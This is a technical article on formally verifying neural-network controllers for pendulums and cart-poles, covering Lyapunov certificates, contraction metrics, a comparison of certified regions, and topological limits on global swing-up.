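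One remedy is to allow a small tolerance. In a sample program, Li and colleagues use the verifier to prove that V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 10⁻⁶ on a box. As long as the state stays in that box, V shrinks by at least a tenth per step, apart from an error of at most 10⁻⁶, so it eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵ or less. With the V from the worked example, that would put the angle within about 0.17° of upright, but the proof doesn't show that the state converges to upright. The term 0.1V(x) is needed because without it, the tolerance would allow V to grow slightly at every step.

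Another option is to exclude a small neighbourhood of the upright state. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* excludes an inner sublevel set {V ≤ c₁} and proves that V decreases between c₁ and a larger level c₂. Together with the condition on the faces of the box, this implies that no trajectory leaves either set and that every trajectory starting in the outer set reaches the inner one in finite time. The rod gets close to upright and stays close, but may wobble forever. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also exclude a neighbourhood, and they acknowledge that this doesn't establish asymptotic stability, the property that nearby states stay near upright and converge to it. Their term "certified region of attraction" therefore overstates what the computation proves.

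In the two-stage experiments, the excluded set takes up less than 0.1% of the certified region. For one of the pendulums, the certified region has an area of about 1,169, in radians times radians per second, and 0.1% of that is the area of a disc with radius 0.6. The percentage alone therefore doesn't rule out leans of 34° inside the excluded set. The bound on the angle depends on the values of c₁ and the shape of V.

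An excluded neighbourhood can also hide a controller that balances at the wrong angle. If the worked controller had a constant error of 0.01 in its torque, the rod would rest about 0.19° from vertical, and a proof that excluded a slightly larger set could still succeed. The two-stage paper found larger errors of this kind in networks released with an earlier method. One of them, for a simple cart without a pole, output 0.37 at the intended rest point, where the correct value was zero. To prevent this, its own controllers use

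u = c tanh(N(x) − N(x*) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c)),

where N is a network, c the torque limit and u* the torque needed at equilibrium. At x = x* the two network terms cancel and u = u*, whatever the weights.

Mistakes in coding the exclusion can be more serious. Yang and colleagues examined a 2023 program by Wu, Clark and colleagues that should have skipped only states whose coordinates were all smaller than 0.1. The code for a planar aircraft skipped any state with even one coordinate smaller than 0.1, so it left much of the box unchecked. After the correction, training for the aircraft no longer succeeded.

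Proving full convergence requires a separate analysis near the equilibrium. If the linearised loop is stable, V decreases on some neighbourhood of upright, and bounds on the nonlinear terms show how large this neighbourhood is. If the neighbourhood contains the excluded set, the two proofs together cover the whole region.

### A certified level for the worked controller

Before trying to prove a level, it helps to look for states that rule out some levels. Under the worked controller, a rod at rest has acceleration 15 sin θ − 6 tanh(4 sin θ). This is zero at upright and also at θ ≈ ±0.364, or about 20.9°, where the motor just balances gravity. A rod that starts at rest there never moves. Since V ≈ 0.155 at these points, no method can certify a level of 0.155 or more for this V.

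The decrease condition fails sooner. At θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.2, V is about 0.0548 and V' is about +0.004, so V is increasing. The rod may still recover from this state, but we can't prove it with this V. In a numerical search, the lowest level at which the condition failed was about 0.051, but the search doesn't rule out failures at lower levels.

The level c = 0.04 has a short proof that includes the equilibrium. Define two ratios,

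σ = sin θ / θ and τ = tanh z / z, with z = 4 sin θ + ω,

and set each ratio to 1 where its denominator is zero. The acceleration is then exactly σ(15 − 24τ)θ − 6τω. It looks like a linear equation, except that its coefficients vary with the state. Substituting it into V' gives

V' = −Aθ² + Bθω − Cω²,

with

- A = σ(24τ − 15)/9
- B = 7/3 − 2τ/3 − 5σ(24τ − 15)/27
- C = (10τ − 1)/9

This expression is negative for every state except upright if A and C are positive and B² < 4AC. The equilibrium is no longer a problem, because the proof now needs a margin on the coefficients, which don't shrink to zero there.

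The last step is to bound the ratios on the sublevel set V ≤ c, where the angle satisfies |θ| ≤ √(15c/17) and the input to the tanh satisfies |z| ≤ √(21c). For c = 0.04 these bounds are about 0.188 and 0.917. Since sin θ / θ and tanh z / z both decrease as θ and z move away from zero, σ lies in [0.994, 1] and τ in [0.79, 1]. Interval arithmetic on this box gives A ≥ 0.437, C ≥ 0.766 and B between 0 and 1.08. So B² ≤ 1.17 < 1.33 ≤ 4AC, which proves the claim without splitting the box.

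Every start with V ≤ 0.04 therefore converges to upright under the differential equation. This set reaches 10.8° in angle and 0.67 radians per second in speed. It covers about 3% of the states from which Gymnasium draws its starts and is only a lower bound on the region of attraction. Proving convergence for levels between 0.04 and 0.051 would take many small boxes, because the margin becomes very small near the state where V' reaches zero.

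### Training a controller together with its certificate

A network with thousands of weights has no such formula, so most recent work trains the controller and a Lyapunov function together. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao used an SMT solver both to verify the result and to find counterexamples during training. Yang and colleagues report that the method had difficulty with more than two state variables. The pendulum in the 2019 paper also had a torque limit of 8.15mgl, more than eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts.

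Counterexample-guided training repeatedly searches for states at which V fails to decrease, adds them to the training data, and adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the violations. Once the search finds no more such states, a verifier checks the whole region. From a poor starting point, counterexamples accumulate faster than training removes them, so training often starts with a controller that already imitates LQR.

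Yang and colleagues reduced the computation in this cycle by searching for counterexamples with gradient steps instead of a solver. They run the verifier only after training. To enlarge S, they pick states just outside the current region and train V to include them. They also penalise large weights, which makes the networks easier to bound. Their pendulum controller has four layers of eight neurons, and verification took 33 seconds. However, their program has to repeat the verification for different values of ρ to find the largest provable one.

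They also certified a pendulum controller that measures only the angle. A second network, called an observer, estimates the full state. At each step it advances its estimate x̂ with the plant model and corrects it according to the difference between the measured and predicted angles. The correction is zero when the two agree, so a correct estimate remains correct. A good controller can fail if its estimate is wrong, so the proof has to cover four variables: the angle, the velocity and the error in the estimate of each.

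The torque limit for this pendulum is mgl/3, slightly lower relative to gravity than the Gymnasium limit. The certified set lies within the box, which allows angles and velocities up to 0.4π and estimation errors up to 0.1π. With a quadratic V, verification took 94 seconds. Yang and colleagues knew of no earlier formal certificate for a neural controller of a pendulum without velocity measurements. Their certificate assumes that the observer has the exact plant model and exact angle measurements, so only the starting state is uncertain.

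Even when the search for counterexamples finds nothing, the verifier's bounds may be too loose to prove the result. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Li et al., 2024) therefore trains on the bounds themselves. The training data are boxes that together cover the region, and the loss penalises a negative lower bound on any box. If training can't raise the bound on a box, the program splits that box and continues with the parts.

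Both approaches need a region to train on. If it is too small, it limits the result, and if it is too large, training tries to satisfy conditions at states from which no controller could succeed. The two-stage method addresses this with a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, which characterises the exact region of attraction. It uses a function W that is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, and tends to 1 at its boundary. Along trajectories it satisfies

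W' = −Ψ(x)(1 − W),

where Ψ is positive away from the equilibrium. A one-variable example is x' = −x + x³. Here W = x² gives W' = −2x²(1 − x²), so Ψ = 2x². W reaches 1 at x = ±1, and these points are indeed the boundary, since larger starts move away from zero.

For a given controller, one such function is

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖φ(t, x)‖ᵖ dt),

where φ(t, x) is the state at time t after starting from x, and a and p are positive constants. States that take a long detour before settling get values close to 1. Computing the integral to the end would be slow. The program instead simulates for a short time T, sometimes only 0.01 seconds, and uses the network's own estimate of W for the rest.

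During the first stage, the program draws some samples from inside the current estimate of the region and others where W is close to 1. Outside samples alone would make the estimate collapse towards upright, and inside samples alone would not make it grow. Every so often, the program simulates trajectories from the current estimate and extends the training box to include the farthest states reached by those that converge. The second stage removes the remaining counterexamples with gradient search. If verification finds another counterexample near the edge of the band, the program raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude it. Boxes that have already passed remain valid, so the program doesn't have to start again.

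An experiment with the cart-pole separates the contributions of the two stages. After the first stage alone, every controller passed a test on randomly sampled trajectories, but none passed either the gradient search for counterexamples or formal verification. With both stages, every controller passed all three tests. No controller passed any test when the first stage used random samples or was skipped.

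Ledesma Martin and Pauli build some of the Lyapunov conditions into the network. Their best design is V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that can't stretch or shrink distances by more than fixed factors. Hence V is zero only at the equilibrium and lies between two multiples of ‖x‖². The solver has to prove only that V decreases, which it does by mixed-integer programming with linear bounds on the plant model. After a successful proof, the program tries to verify successive rings around the original box without retraining, which raised the mean certified area for their pendulum from 132 to 821. A more flexible V is not always better, since an ordinary quadratic V reached 324 on average, more than any of the four other neural designs and nearly three times the lowest of them.

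### Certified regions compared

The table gives mean certified areas for the pendulum and four-dimensional volumes for the cart-pole, along with the number of successful runs out of five. All figures except Ledesma Martin and Pauli's come from the comparison in the two-stage paper. Wu and colleagues' cart-pole method uses mixed-integer programming.

| Plant and limit | Method | Mean certified region | Successful runs |
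|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 8.15mgl | Yang and colleagues | 70.6 | 5 |
| Pendulum, 8.15mgl | *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* | 487.5 | 4 |
| Pendulum, 8.15mgl | Ledesma Martin and Pauli | 820.7 | 5 |
| Pendulum, 8.15mgl | *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* | 2,946.5 | 5 |
| Pendulum, 1.02mgl | Yang and colleagues | 217.3 | 3 |
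| Pendulum, 1.02mgl | *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* | 306.3 | 2 |
| Pendulum, 1.02mgl | *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* | 1,169.2 | 5 |
| Cart-pole, 30 N | Wu and colleagues | 0.021 | 5 |
| Cart-pole, 30 N | *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* | 0.927 | 1 |
| Cart-pole, 30 N | *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* | 306.1 | 5 |

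The pendulum areas are much larger than the Gymnasium pendulum's whole state space, which has an area of about 100, partly because these experiments treat θ as a number on a line. Yang and colleagues' box runs from −12 to 12 radians, almost two full turns each way. At θ = 2π and ω = 0 the rod is already upright, but a controller certified at that state has to turn it back through a full revolution to reach θ = 0. A large area can therefore count the same physical position several times, and the controller has to keep track of turns. No continuous controller can bring every state to upright when the angle is on a circle.

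The size of the box also limits the area that can be certified. Yang and colleagues' box has an area of 576, so no region inside it could come near 2,946. Part of the improvement in the two-stage results therefore comes from letting the box grow. The training procedure also strongly affects the certified area. Yang and colleagues' method certified a larger mean area with the weak motor than with the strong one, even though a controller designed for the weak motor would also be allowed on the strong one. These areas therefore reflect what a training run managed to certify more than what the motor makes possible.

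The two-stage results are about the differential equation, whereas the other methods in the table prove results about discrete-time maps. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, for instance, use explicit Euler with h = 0.05. So the larger region doesn't necessarily mean a stronger version of the same theorem.

The motor can hold the rod still at any angle, even on the pendulum with the smaller torque limit, 1.02mgl. Verifying each of the two pendulums in continuous time took about four seconds with α,β-CROWN and between 24 and 29 minutes with dReal.

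The cart-pole is much harder to verify. Its cart has a mass of 1 kg, its pole 0.1 kg, and the force may reach 30 newtons, three times the limit in the model of Cyranka and colleagues for a similar total mass. A four-dimensional cube with a volume of 306 has sides of about 4.2, compared with 0.98 for certified training and 0.38 for the method of Wu and colleagues. Verifying the two-stage controller took 76,443 seconds, or about 21 hours, and dReal returned no result. Yang and colleagues verified a discrete-time cart-pole controller from the method of Wu and colleagues in 129 seconds. The continuous-time problem has two more variables than the pendulum, and the verifier must also bound the products in ∇V·f, which linear bounds handle poorly.

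### Controllers selected for their proofs

These methods may make verification look easier than it is, because they keep the controllers for which a proof succeeds, and much of the training pushes the weights towards functions that are easy to bound. A success rate of five out of five would then describe the training procedure, and we could infer little from it about a controller trained for reward alone.

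There is good evidence for this. The controllers are small. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's has 177 parameters and begins by imitating LQR. Yang and colleagues' penalty on large weights and certified training both favour networks with tight bounds. It is hard to tell how much this preference reduces performance. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compare certified area, the size of the verified box, running time, the number of verification rounds and the success rate, but not how fast the rod settles or how much torque it takes.

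When an engineer is free to choose the controller, the selection doesn't weaken the proof, because the theorem covers the network that will run, however the engineer found it. Not every result requires a strong motor, since the angle-only pendulum's torque is limited to mgl/3.

The objection is stronger when the controller is fixed. In principle, a suitable V exists for any controller that brings nearby states to upright exponentially fast, because Zubov's construction builds V from the controller's own trajectories. But that V may be too complicated for a verifier to handle. Yang and colleagues applied their verifier to existing models from Wu and colleagues and certified larger regions with the same networks, but those models already came with Lyapunov functions, from a method that trains networks to be verifiable.

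Sum-of-squares methods can start from a fixed controller. Li and colleagues count *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), by Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, among the approaches based on convex optimisation. For the worked controller, the polynomial inequality that replaces the tanh is simple. If w = tanh z and |z| ≤ 0.917, then

(w − 0.79z)(z − w) ≥ 0.

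This inequality contains the same information as the bound on τ. A large network needs one for every neuron, and each one adds a variable. The bounds also loosen as the region grows.

Joint training can remove a real obstacle by changing the controller's weights, which no verifier can do for a fixed controller. The rest points at θ ≈ ±0.364, for example, belong to the worked controller, so a better V won't get rid of them. Doubling the controller's input weights, to u = −2 tanh(8 sin θ + 2ω), moves the rest points out to about ±0.410, close to the limit of ±0.412 that the motor's strength imposes on any controller.

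## Contraction: proving that trajectories approach each other

A contraction metric measures the distance between two trajectories of the same closed loop, whereas a Lyapunov function measures how far the state is from upright. The aim is to prove that the distance between trajectories shrinks at a guaranteed rate. This property is stronger than convergence to upright, and it also lets a controller follow a moving target.

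### The inequality

Take two nearby states, x and x + δ, and let both move under x' = f(x). To first order the gap obeys δ' = J(x)δ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. A metric M(x) assigns to each state a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, and the squared length of the gap is δᵀM(x)δ. Its derivative along the motion is δᵀ(Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ)δ, where Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory. The length therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct) if

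Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ + 2cM ⪯ 0,

which means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. A contraction region is a set of states where this holds everywhere for some fixed c > 0.

For the worked controller, the Lyapunov function from the balancing proof supplies a constant metric, with V = xᵀMx and Ṁ = 0. Let q = 1/cosh²(4 sin θ + ω), which is the slope of the tanh at the current state. The entries of JᵀM + MJ are then

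- top left: (15 − 24q) cos θ / 9
- bottom right: (1 − 10q) / 9
- both off-diagonal entries: 7/6 − q/3 + 5(15 − 24q) cos θ / 54

At the upright position, q = 1 and the matrix is −I. On the set V ≤ 0.01, q is between 0.816 and 1, and cos θ is between 0.995 and 1. Interval arithmetic shows that the top-left entry is below −0.506, the bottom-right entry is below −0.795, and the off-diagonal entries are between 0 and 0.473. The product of the diagonal entries is at least 0.402, which exceeds 0.473² ≈ 0.224, so both eigenvalues are negative throughout the set.

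With this metric, the inequality fails at some states once the level exceeds about 0.012, although the same V proved convergence up to 0.04. The limit is lower because contraction depends on the slope of the tanh at the current state, which falls faster as the tanh flattens than tanh z / z, the average slope between upright and the current state that determines convergence. A metric that varies with the state can prove contraction over a larger region, because Ṁ can compensate where the gap between trajectories briefly grows.

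### From neighbours to distant pairs

The inequality applies to infinitesimally close trajectories. To compare two distant ones, we connect their starting states with a path and let every point on it move under the dynamics. As long as the whole path stays in the contraction region, each small piece of it shrinks, so the whole path does too. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, points out that the path may leave the region even if the two trajectories stay inside. This can't happen if the region is convex and forward-invariant.

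The set V ≤ 0.01 is convex because it is an ellipse, and the Lyapunov proof already shows that it is invariant. Any two trajectories that start there therefore approach each other. If the eigenvalues of M lie between a and b, their ordinary distance satisfies

‖x₁(t) − x₂(t)‖ ≤ √(b/a) e^(−ct) ‖x₁(0) − x₂(0)‖.

Here √(b/a) ≈ 3.6, so the bound allows the distance to grow at first. Preciado uses the unused margin to increase the rate by η/(2b) when every eigenvalue of the matrix is at most −η. The bounds above give η ≈ 0.155 and b ≈ 1.17, hence a rate of about 0.066 per second. With this rate and the initial factor of 3.6, the bound guarantees that a gap has halved only after about 30 seconds, whereas the linearised motion reduces every gap by more than 90% within two seconds. A certified rate can therefore depend more on the chosen metric than on the controller.

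### Moving targets and model errors

Suppose x*(t) is a motion that the plant can follow under a torque u*(t). Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, track it with

u = π(x) − π(x*(t)) + u*(t).

On the target, the first two terms cancel and the torque is u*. The last two terms add a torque that depends on time but not on x. For the pendulum, this torque leaves J unchanged, so the inequality still holds if the metric is constant. The target is a trajectory of the new closed loop, so neighbouring trajectories converge to it.

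The controller from the worked example can hold the rod at a lean of 0.05 radians this way. Staying there requires a torque of about −0.250, but π gives −0.395, so the tracking law adds the difference and becomes π(x) + 0.145. Trajectories that start in a small ellipse around the leaning position then converge to it.

If M varies with the state, the added torque must not affect Ṁ. The pendulum's torque acts directly on ω, so a metric that depends only on θ meets this condition. This condition is harder to meet for the cart-pole, where the effect of the force depends on the pole's angle. The sum of the three terms can also exceed the torque limit, and Harapanahalli and colleagues leave bounded inputs to future work.

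The margin also covers some errors in the plant model. Let δ₀ bound the size of the missing term in f, let δ₁ bound its Jacobian, and let μ₁ bound how quickly M varies. Preciado proves that the true system still contracts if

η > μ₁δ₀ + 2bδ₁.

When the metric is constant, μ₁ = 0, so a constant torque error does not reduce the margin, though it moves the rest point. An error in the gravity coefficient does reduce the margin. For the worked controller, the condition allows δ₁ up to about 0.066, so the true coefficient could differ from 15 by only 0.4%. The trajectories must also stay in the region under the true dynamics.

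### Checking the matrix on a box

For a neural controller, J contains the derivatives of the network. These are products of the weight matrices and diagonal matrices of neuron slopes, so interval bounds on the slopes give bounds on the derivatives. *Neural Exponential Stabilization of Control-affine Nonlinear Systems* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) uses the same two slope bounds everywhere, 0.2 and 1 for its inverted pendulum. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Alexander Davydov) gets tighter bounds by computing the range of each neuron's input on each box. It uses smooth activation functions such as softplus, log(1 + eˣ), whose slope rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the bounds on the slope are its values at the two ends of the input range.

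Bounding every entry of the contraction matrix A(x) on a box still leaves infinitely many matrices to check. Davydov replaces them with one matrix U. Each diagonal entry of U is the upper bound on the corresponding entry of A, and each off-diagonal entry is the largest absolute value that the bounds allow. For any vector v,

vᵀA(x)v ≤ |v|ᵀU|v|,

where |v| contains the absolute values of the entries of v. If the largest eigenvalue of U is zero or negative, A(x) has no positive eigenvalue anywhere on the box. U is a Metzler matrix, which means that its off-diagonal entries are nonnegative.

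For the worked controller on V ≤ 0.01, U has −0.506 and −0.795 on the diagonal and 0.473 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is about −0.156, which gives the margin η above. The older Gershgorin test adds the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in each row to the diagonal entry. The largest sum is −0.033, which also proves contraction, but with only about a fifth of the margin.

Taking absolute values discards signs that may matter. Harapanahalli and colleagues give the example of an n × n matrix with every entry equal to −t, where t > 0. It has no positive eigenvalue, but replacing the off-diagonal entries with their absolute values produces an eigenvalue of t(n − 2). This is zero for the pendulum's two variables and 2t for the cart-pole's four.

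They check corners instead. Let C hold the midpoints of the entry bounds and R the half-widths. For a fixed v, the worst matrix within the bounds has the upper value of entry (i, j) where vᵢvⱼ is positive and the lower value where it is negative. Only the signs of v matter, so it is enough to check the 2ⁿ matrices

C + DRD,

where D is diagonal with entries ±1. That makes 4 matrices for the pendulum and 16 for the cart-pole. Trying every combination of endpoints would take 16 and 65,536.

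For a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix, the corner test gives the same answer as the Metzler test, because changing the sign of the off-diagonal entries leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Any improvement for the pendulum must therefore come from tighter entry bounds. Harapanahalli and colleagues obtain these by writing M = ΘᵀΘ and bounding

G = Θᵀ[Θ̇ + Θ(J + cI)],

which satisfies G + Gᵀ = Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ + 2cM. G isn't symmetric, but it combines Θ̇ and Θ(J + cI) before multiplying by Θᵀ, so fewer repeated variables lose their connection. In their one-variable example, Θ lies in [0.5, 1], Θ̇ in [−2, −1.5] and J in [−1, 1], with c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic on the symmetric expression gives [−5.75, 1.5], which decides nothing. On 2G, which is the same quantity, it gives [−5, 0] and proves the inequality.

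This method's test case is a quadrotor with ten state variables, not a pendulum. Training and verification took under ten minutes, excluding compilation. For the quadrotor, the corner test needs 1,024 matrices per box, while a uniform grid with only ten points per variable would have ten billion points.

Grid checks can succeed in low dimensions if they include a margin to account for the states between grid points. Preciado requires the largest eigenvalue at each grid point to be below −Lτ, where L bounds how fast the tested quantity changes and τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. He rounds every inequality outwards. He also points out that training can stall if the loss requires a margin smaller than Lτ, because the loss can reach zero while the verifier still rejects the metric. Raising the training margin prevents this stall, but it didn't increase the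 number of certified metrics in his matched polynomial experiments.

### Two experiments on the pendulum

Davydov trained a controller with two hidden layers of 16 neurons together with a metric network that has two hidden layers of 32. The torque limit was 4mgℓ. Training began on the box |θ| ≤ 0.01π, |ω| ≤ 0.05, which the program divided into 16² = 256 equal boxes. The loss added up the positive eigenvalues of U over these boxes, and whenever it reached zero the program enlarged the region. If 2,000 epochs passed without success, it used a finer grid. After 20,000 epochs the certified region was

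|θ| ≤ 0.89π, |ω| ≤ 5.33,

which extends to 160° from upright. Davydov gives neither the final number of boxes nor the running time.

The region is large, but the test proves only that small gaps between trajectories don't grow, because Davydov sets c = 0 in the analysis. A strictly negative bound in every box would give a positive rate, but he doesn't report one. Like the boxes in the Lyapunov proofs, the region isn't forward invariant, because a rod can leave through a corner. The certificate therefore doesn't prove that every start in the region converges to upright.

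A region with slanted or curved sides can avoid the problem at the corners. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) train neural controllers together with invariant polytopes, regions with flat faces that need not line up with the coordinate axes. The quadrotor controller has no guarantee that its trajectories stay in the verified region, and some simulated trajectories left it before returning.

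Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, start from an invariant set. They took a pendulum controller and its Lyapunov function from Yang and colleagues, already trained, and left the controller unchanged. The closed loop is an explicit Euler map g with h = 0.05. Its network may use ReLU, which has no derivative at zero, so their condition compares two nearby states directly:

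(g(x + δ) − g(x))ᵀ M(g(x)) (g(x + δ) − g(x)) ≤ r² δᵀM(x)δ,

for some r below 1 and every small δ for which both states lie in the invariant set. Joining short steps along a path extends the result to distant pairs.

α,β-CROWN proved contraction on 88.6% of the certified region of attraction in 5.8 hours, while a pendulum Lyapunov proof by Yang and colleagues took 33 seconds. The verifier has to split boxes in both x and δ, which is four variables for the pendulum and would be eight for the cart-pole. Both sides of the condition are also zero at δ = 0 for every x, so there is no margin there, and the paper doesn't explain how the verifier decides boxes that contain δ = 0. It also doesn't report the value of r or the number of boxes.

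A constant metric certified no useful region for this pendulum. In the paper's three other examples, which have no neural controller, constant metrics covered 14% to 34% of the region of attraction, while neural metrics covered at least 92%. This suggests that the metric often has to vary with the state to cover a large region.

### Why contraction cannot cover the whole swing-up

At an equilibrium f = 0, so Ṁ = 0. The inequality then requires every eigenvalue of J to have real part at most −c, so no metric can satisfy it at an unstable equilibrium. The worked controller has two such equilibria, at θ ≈ ±0.364, where J has an eigenvalue of about +2.5.

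With the Gymnasium motor, no smooth controller that stabilises the upright position can have a contraction region containing every resting state from upright to just beyond 23.6°. Such a controller gives a resting rod with a small positive lean a negative acceleration. Beyond 23.6°, gravity outweighs the motor, so the acceleration is positive. The acceleration must therefore be zero at some angle in between, and at the first such angle J has a zero or positive eigenvalue. Davydov's region extends much further because his motor can hold the rod at any angle.

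A connected, invariant contraction region cannot contain two equilibria, even if both are stable, because the distance between any two trajectories in the region must tend to zero and two equilibria stay the same distance apart forever. It also cannot contain both the upright equilibrium and a periodic orbit, since the orbit never converges to upright. This restriction applies to the trained controllers for which Cyranka and colleagues proved that periodic orbits exist.

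Swing-up also requires some neighbouring trajectories to separate. Two rods that start in almost the same state near the hanging position may swing up on opposite sides, one on the left and the other on the right. Both end upright, but the short path that joined their starting states now stretches all the way round the circle of angles, so it can't shrink to a point. Near upright, a stabilising controller doesn't have to separate neighbouring trajectories, and a small enough region there always contracts if the linearised closed loop is stable.

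## Swing-up: what can be proved from distant starts

Contraction fails over a whole swing-up because some neighbouring trajectories must separate. Convergence is a weaker property, because trajectories can separate on the way up and still end upright. But with any continuous controller, however well trained, some starts never lead to the upright position.

### The other rest points

Take any controller for the Gymnasium pendulum whose torque is a continuous function π(cos θ, sin θ, ω). Networks of tanh or ReLU neurons are continuous, and clipping the output to the torque limit keeps them so. When the rod is at rest, its acceleration is

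a(θ) = 15 sin θ + 3π(cos θ, sin θ, 0).

This function is continuous and repeats after every full turn. Wherever it is zero, a rod that starts at rest stays at rest forever.

If the upright position is stable, the acceleration a(θ) is negative at small positive leans and positive at small negative ones. Otherwise a rod at rest near the top would either stay where it is or speed up away from upright. As θ goes round the circle from just above 0 to just below 2π, the acceleration therefore starts negative and ends positive, so it must be zero somewhere in between. A rod that starts at rest at that angle never reaches upright.

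The contraction argument already placed one such rest point within 23.6° of upright. There is another within 23.6° of the hanging position, because the limited torque can't make a(θ) negative where sin θ = 0.4 or positive where sin θ = −0.4, so a continuous a(θ) must be zero somewhere between those angles. This proof uses only continuity and the torque limit, so it holds even for controllers that don't stabilise the upright position. Therefore, no continuous controller with these three inputs can bring every start of the Gymnasium pendulum upright. Both Euler rules leave a state unchanged when its speed and acceleration are zero, so the simulator has the same rest points at any step size.

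For the worked controller, a(θ) = 15 sin θ − 6 tanh(4 sin θ). This is zero at upright, at hanging and at the two known rest points 20.9° from upright, where sin θ ≈ ±0.356. It is also zero at the two angles 20.9° from hanging, because sin θ has the same values there. Near each of these last two angles, a small deviation φ obeys φ'' ≈ −9.4φ − 1.2φ', a damped oscillation, so these rest points attract all nearby starts. From these starts, the rod settles 20.9° from straight down while the motor applies a steady torque of 1.78.

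For this controller, an energy-like function shows where every start ends. Let

E = ω²/2 − ∫₀^θ a(s) ds.

The integral of a over a full turn is zero, so E has the same value each time the rod returns to a state. Along the motion,

E' = −6ω[tanh(4 sin θ + ω) − tanh(4 sin θ)],

which is negative whenever the rod is moving, because tanh is increasing. The rod therefore can't spin or oscillate forever, and LaSalle's invariance principle, a standard extension of Lyapunov's method, implies that it converges to one of the six rest points. If it starts at rest, it never has enough E to cross the angles 20.9° from upright. It therefore converges to upright if its initial lean is less than 20.9°, and otherwise never does. Only 11.6% of resting angles lead upright.

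### Loops on a cylinder

The argument so far depends on the pendulum's equation and on a controller without memory. *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion* (Bhat and Bernstein, 2000) proves a more general theorem. The pendulum's states form a cylinder, with the angle running round it and the velocity along it. The states with zero velocity form a loop once round the cylinder, and the controlled pendulum's motion moves and deforms this loop over time without tearing it. If the upright state were stable and attracted every state, the whole loop would be close to upright at some common time. But a loop that goes once round a cylinder can't shrink to a small loop without tearing, so the upright state can't both be stable and attract every state.

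Convergence alone wouldn't be enough for this argument, because a point can attract every start without being stable. Bhat and Bernstein give the example θ' = sin²(θ/2) on a circle. Every start tends to θ = 0, but starts just above zero first travel almost the whole way round.

The theorem also covers continuous controllers with memory, such as one that estimates the velocity with an observer. It applies to the cart-pole because the pole rotates, though the states from which the controller fails need not be rest points. In the cart-pole equations of Cyranka and colleagues, the cart and pole can stay at rest only if the pole is upright or hanging and the force is zero. A controller that always pushes the cart when the pole hangs at rest therefore has no rest point with the pole hanging, but by the theorem some starts would still fail to converge.

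If θ is treated as a number on a line, as in the balancing results, the law u = −kθ − cω can bring every θ to zero, which seems to avoid the obstruction. But a rod that is already upright can then make needless whole turns, which Bhat and Bernstein call unwinding.

### Almost every start

The usual compromise is almost global stability, which means that the region of attraction is open and dense and the states outside it have measure zero. A random start therefore has probability zero of falling outside the region. *Attitude Control of Rigid Bodies* (2022), a survey on controlling the orientation of bodies such as satellites, describes almost global stability as the best that continuous state feedback can achieve.

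For the pendulum, these remaining states usually include whole curves. If a(θ) crosses zero with a positive slope, the linearised motion there has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The rest point is then a saddle, and a curve of moving states converges to it. Stable and unstable rest points tend to come in pairs. *Topological Obstructions to Stability and Stabilization* (Jongeneel and Moulay, 2023) illustrates this with flows on a circle and with the inverted pendulum.

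A controller can have another rest point and still be almost global. The worked controller is not almost global, because its lower rest points attract whole regions of starts. A good swing-up controller also has a rest point near the hanging position, but nearby states must move away from it.

Han and Yang trained a small neural network on just 50 values of the optimal swing-up cost and report that the resulting controller "can globally swing up the pendulum". They make a similar claim for the cart-pole. Their evidence is numerical. If the torque is continuous and repeats with every full turn, some starts must fail, so the controller can succeed from almost every start at best.

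Even with an almost global controller, no single time limit holds for every start that reaches the top, because states close enough to a failing start stay near its trajectory for arbitrarily long. With the worked controller, a rod at rest 10⁻⁶ radians inside the 20.9° limit takes nearly five seconds to move its first tenth of a radian. If a theorem states that every start in a set reaches the top by time T, the set must therefore exclude a neighbourhood of each failing start.

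### Controllers that jump

A controller can avoid the obstruction if its torque jumps. One such controller always applies full torque in the direction of motion. When the rod is momentarily at rest, the controller pushes in the direction gravity pulls, or in the positive direction if the rod hangs straight down. The acceleration at rest jumps from +6 to −6 at the hanging position without passing through zero, so there is no rest point nearby. Another rule can take over near the top. *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) lists discontinuous, hybrid and time-varying feedback as alternatives for tasks that continuous feedback can't perform.

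Optimal control also leads to jumps. Han and Yang found that two different motions have the same minimum cost from the hanging position and from states along spiral curves. A controller that follows the lower-cost motion must switch from one motion to the other when the state crosses such a curve.

Jumps make verification harder. With the rule above, the torque enclosure for a box that contains both directions of motion can span the full range from −2 to 2. The accelerations then span at least 12 radians per second squared, no matter how small the box. Over one step of 0.05 seconds, this widens the velocity enclosure by 0.6 radians per second. The verifier has to divide the box along the jump and follow the two pieces separately, and each piece may reach another jump later. In continuous time, it also has to enclose the time of each crossing.

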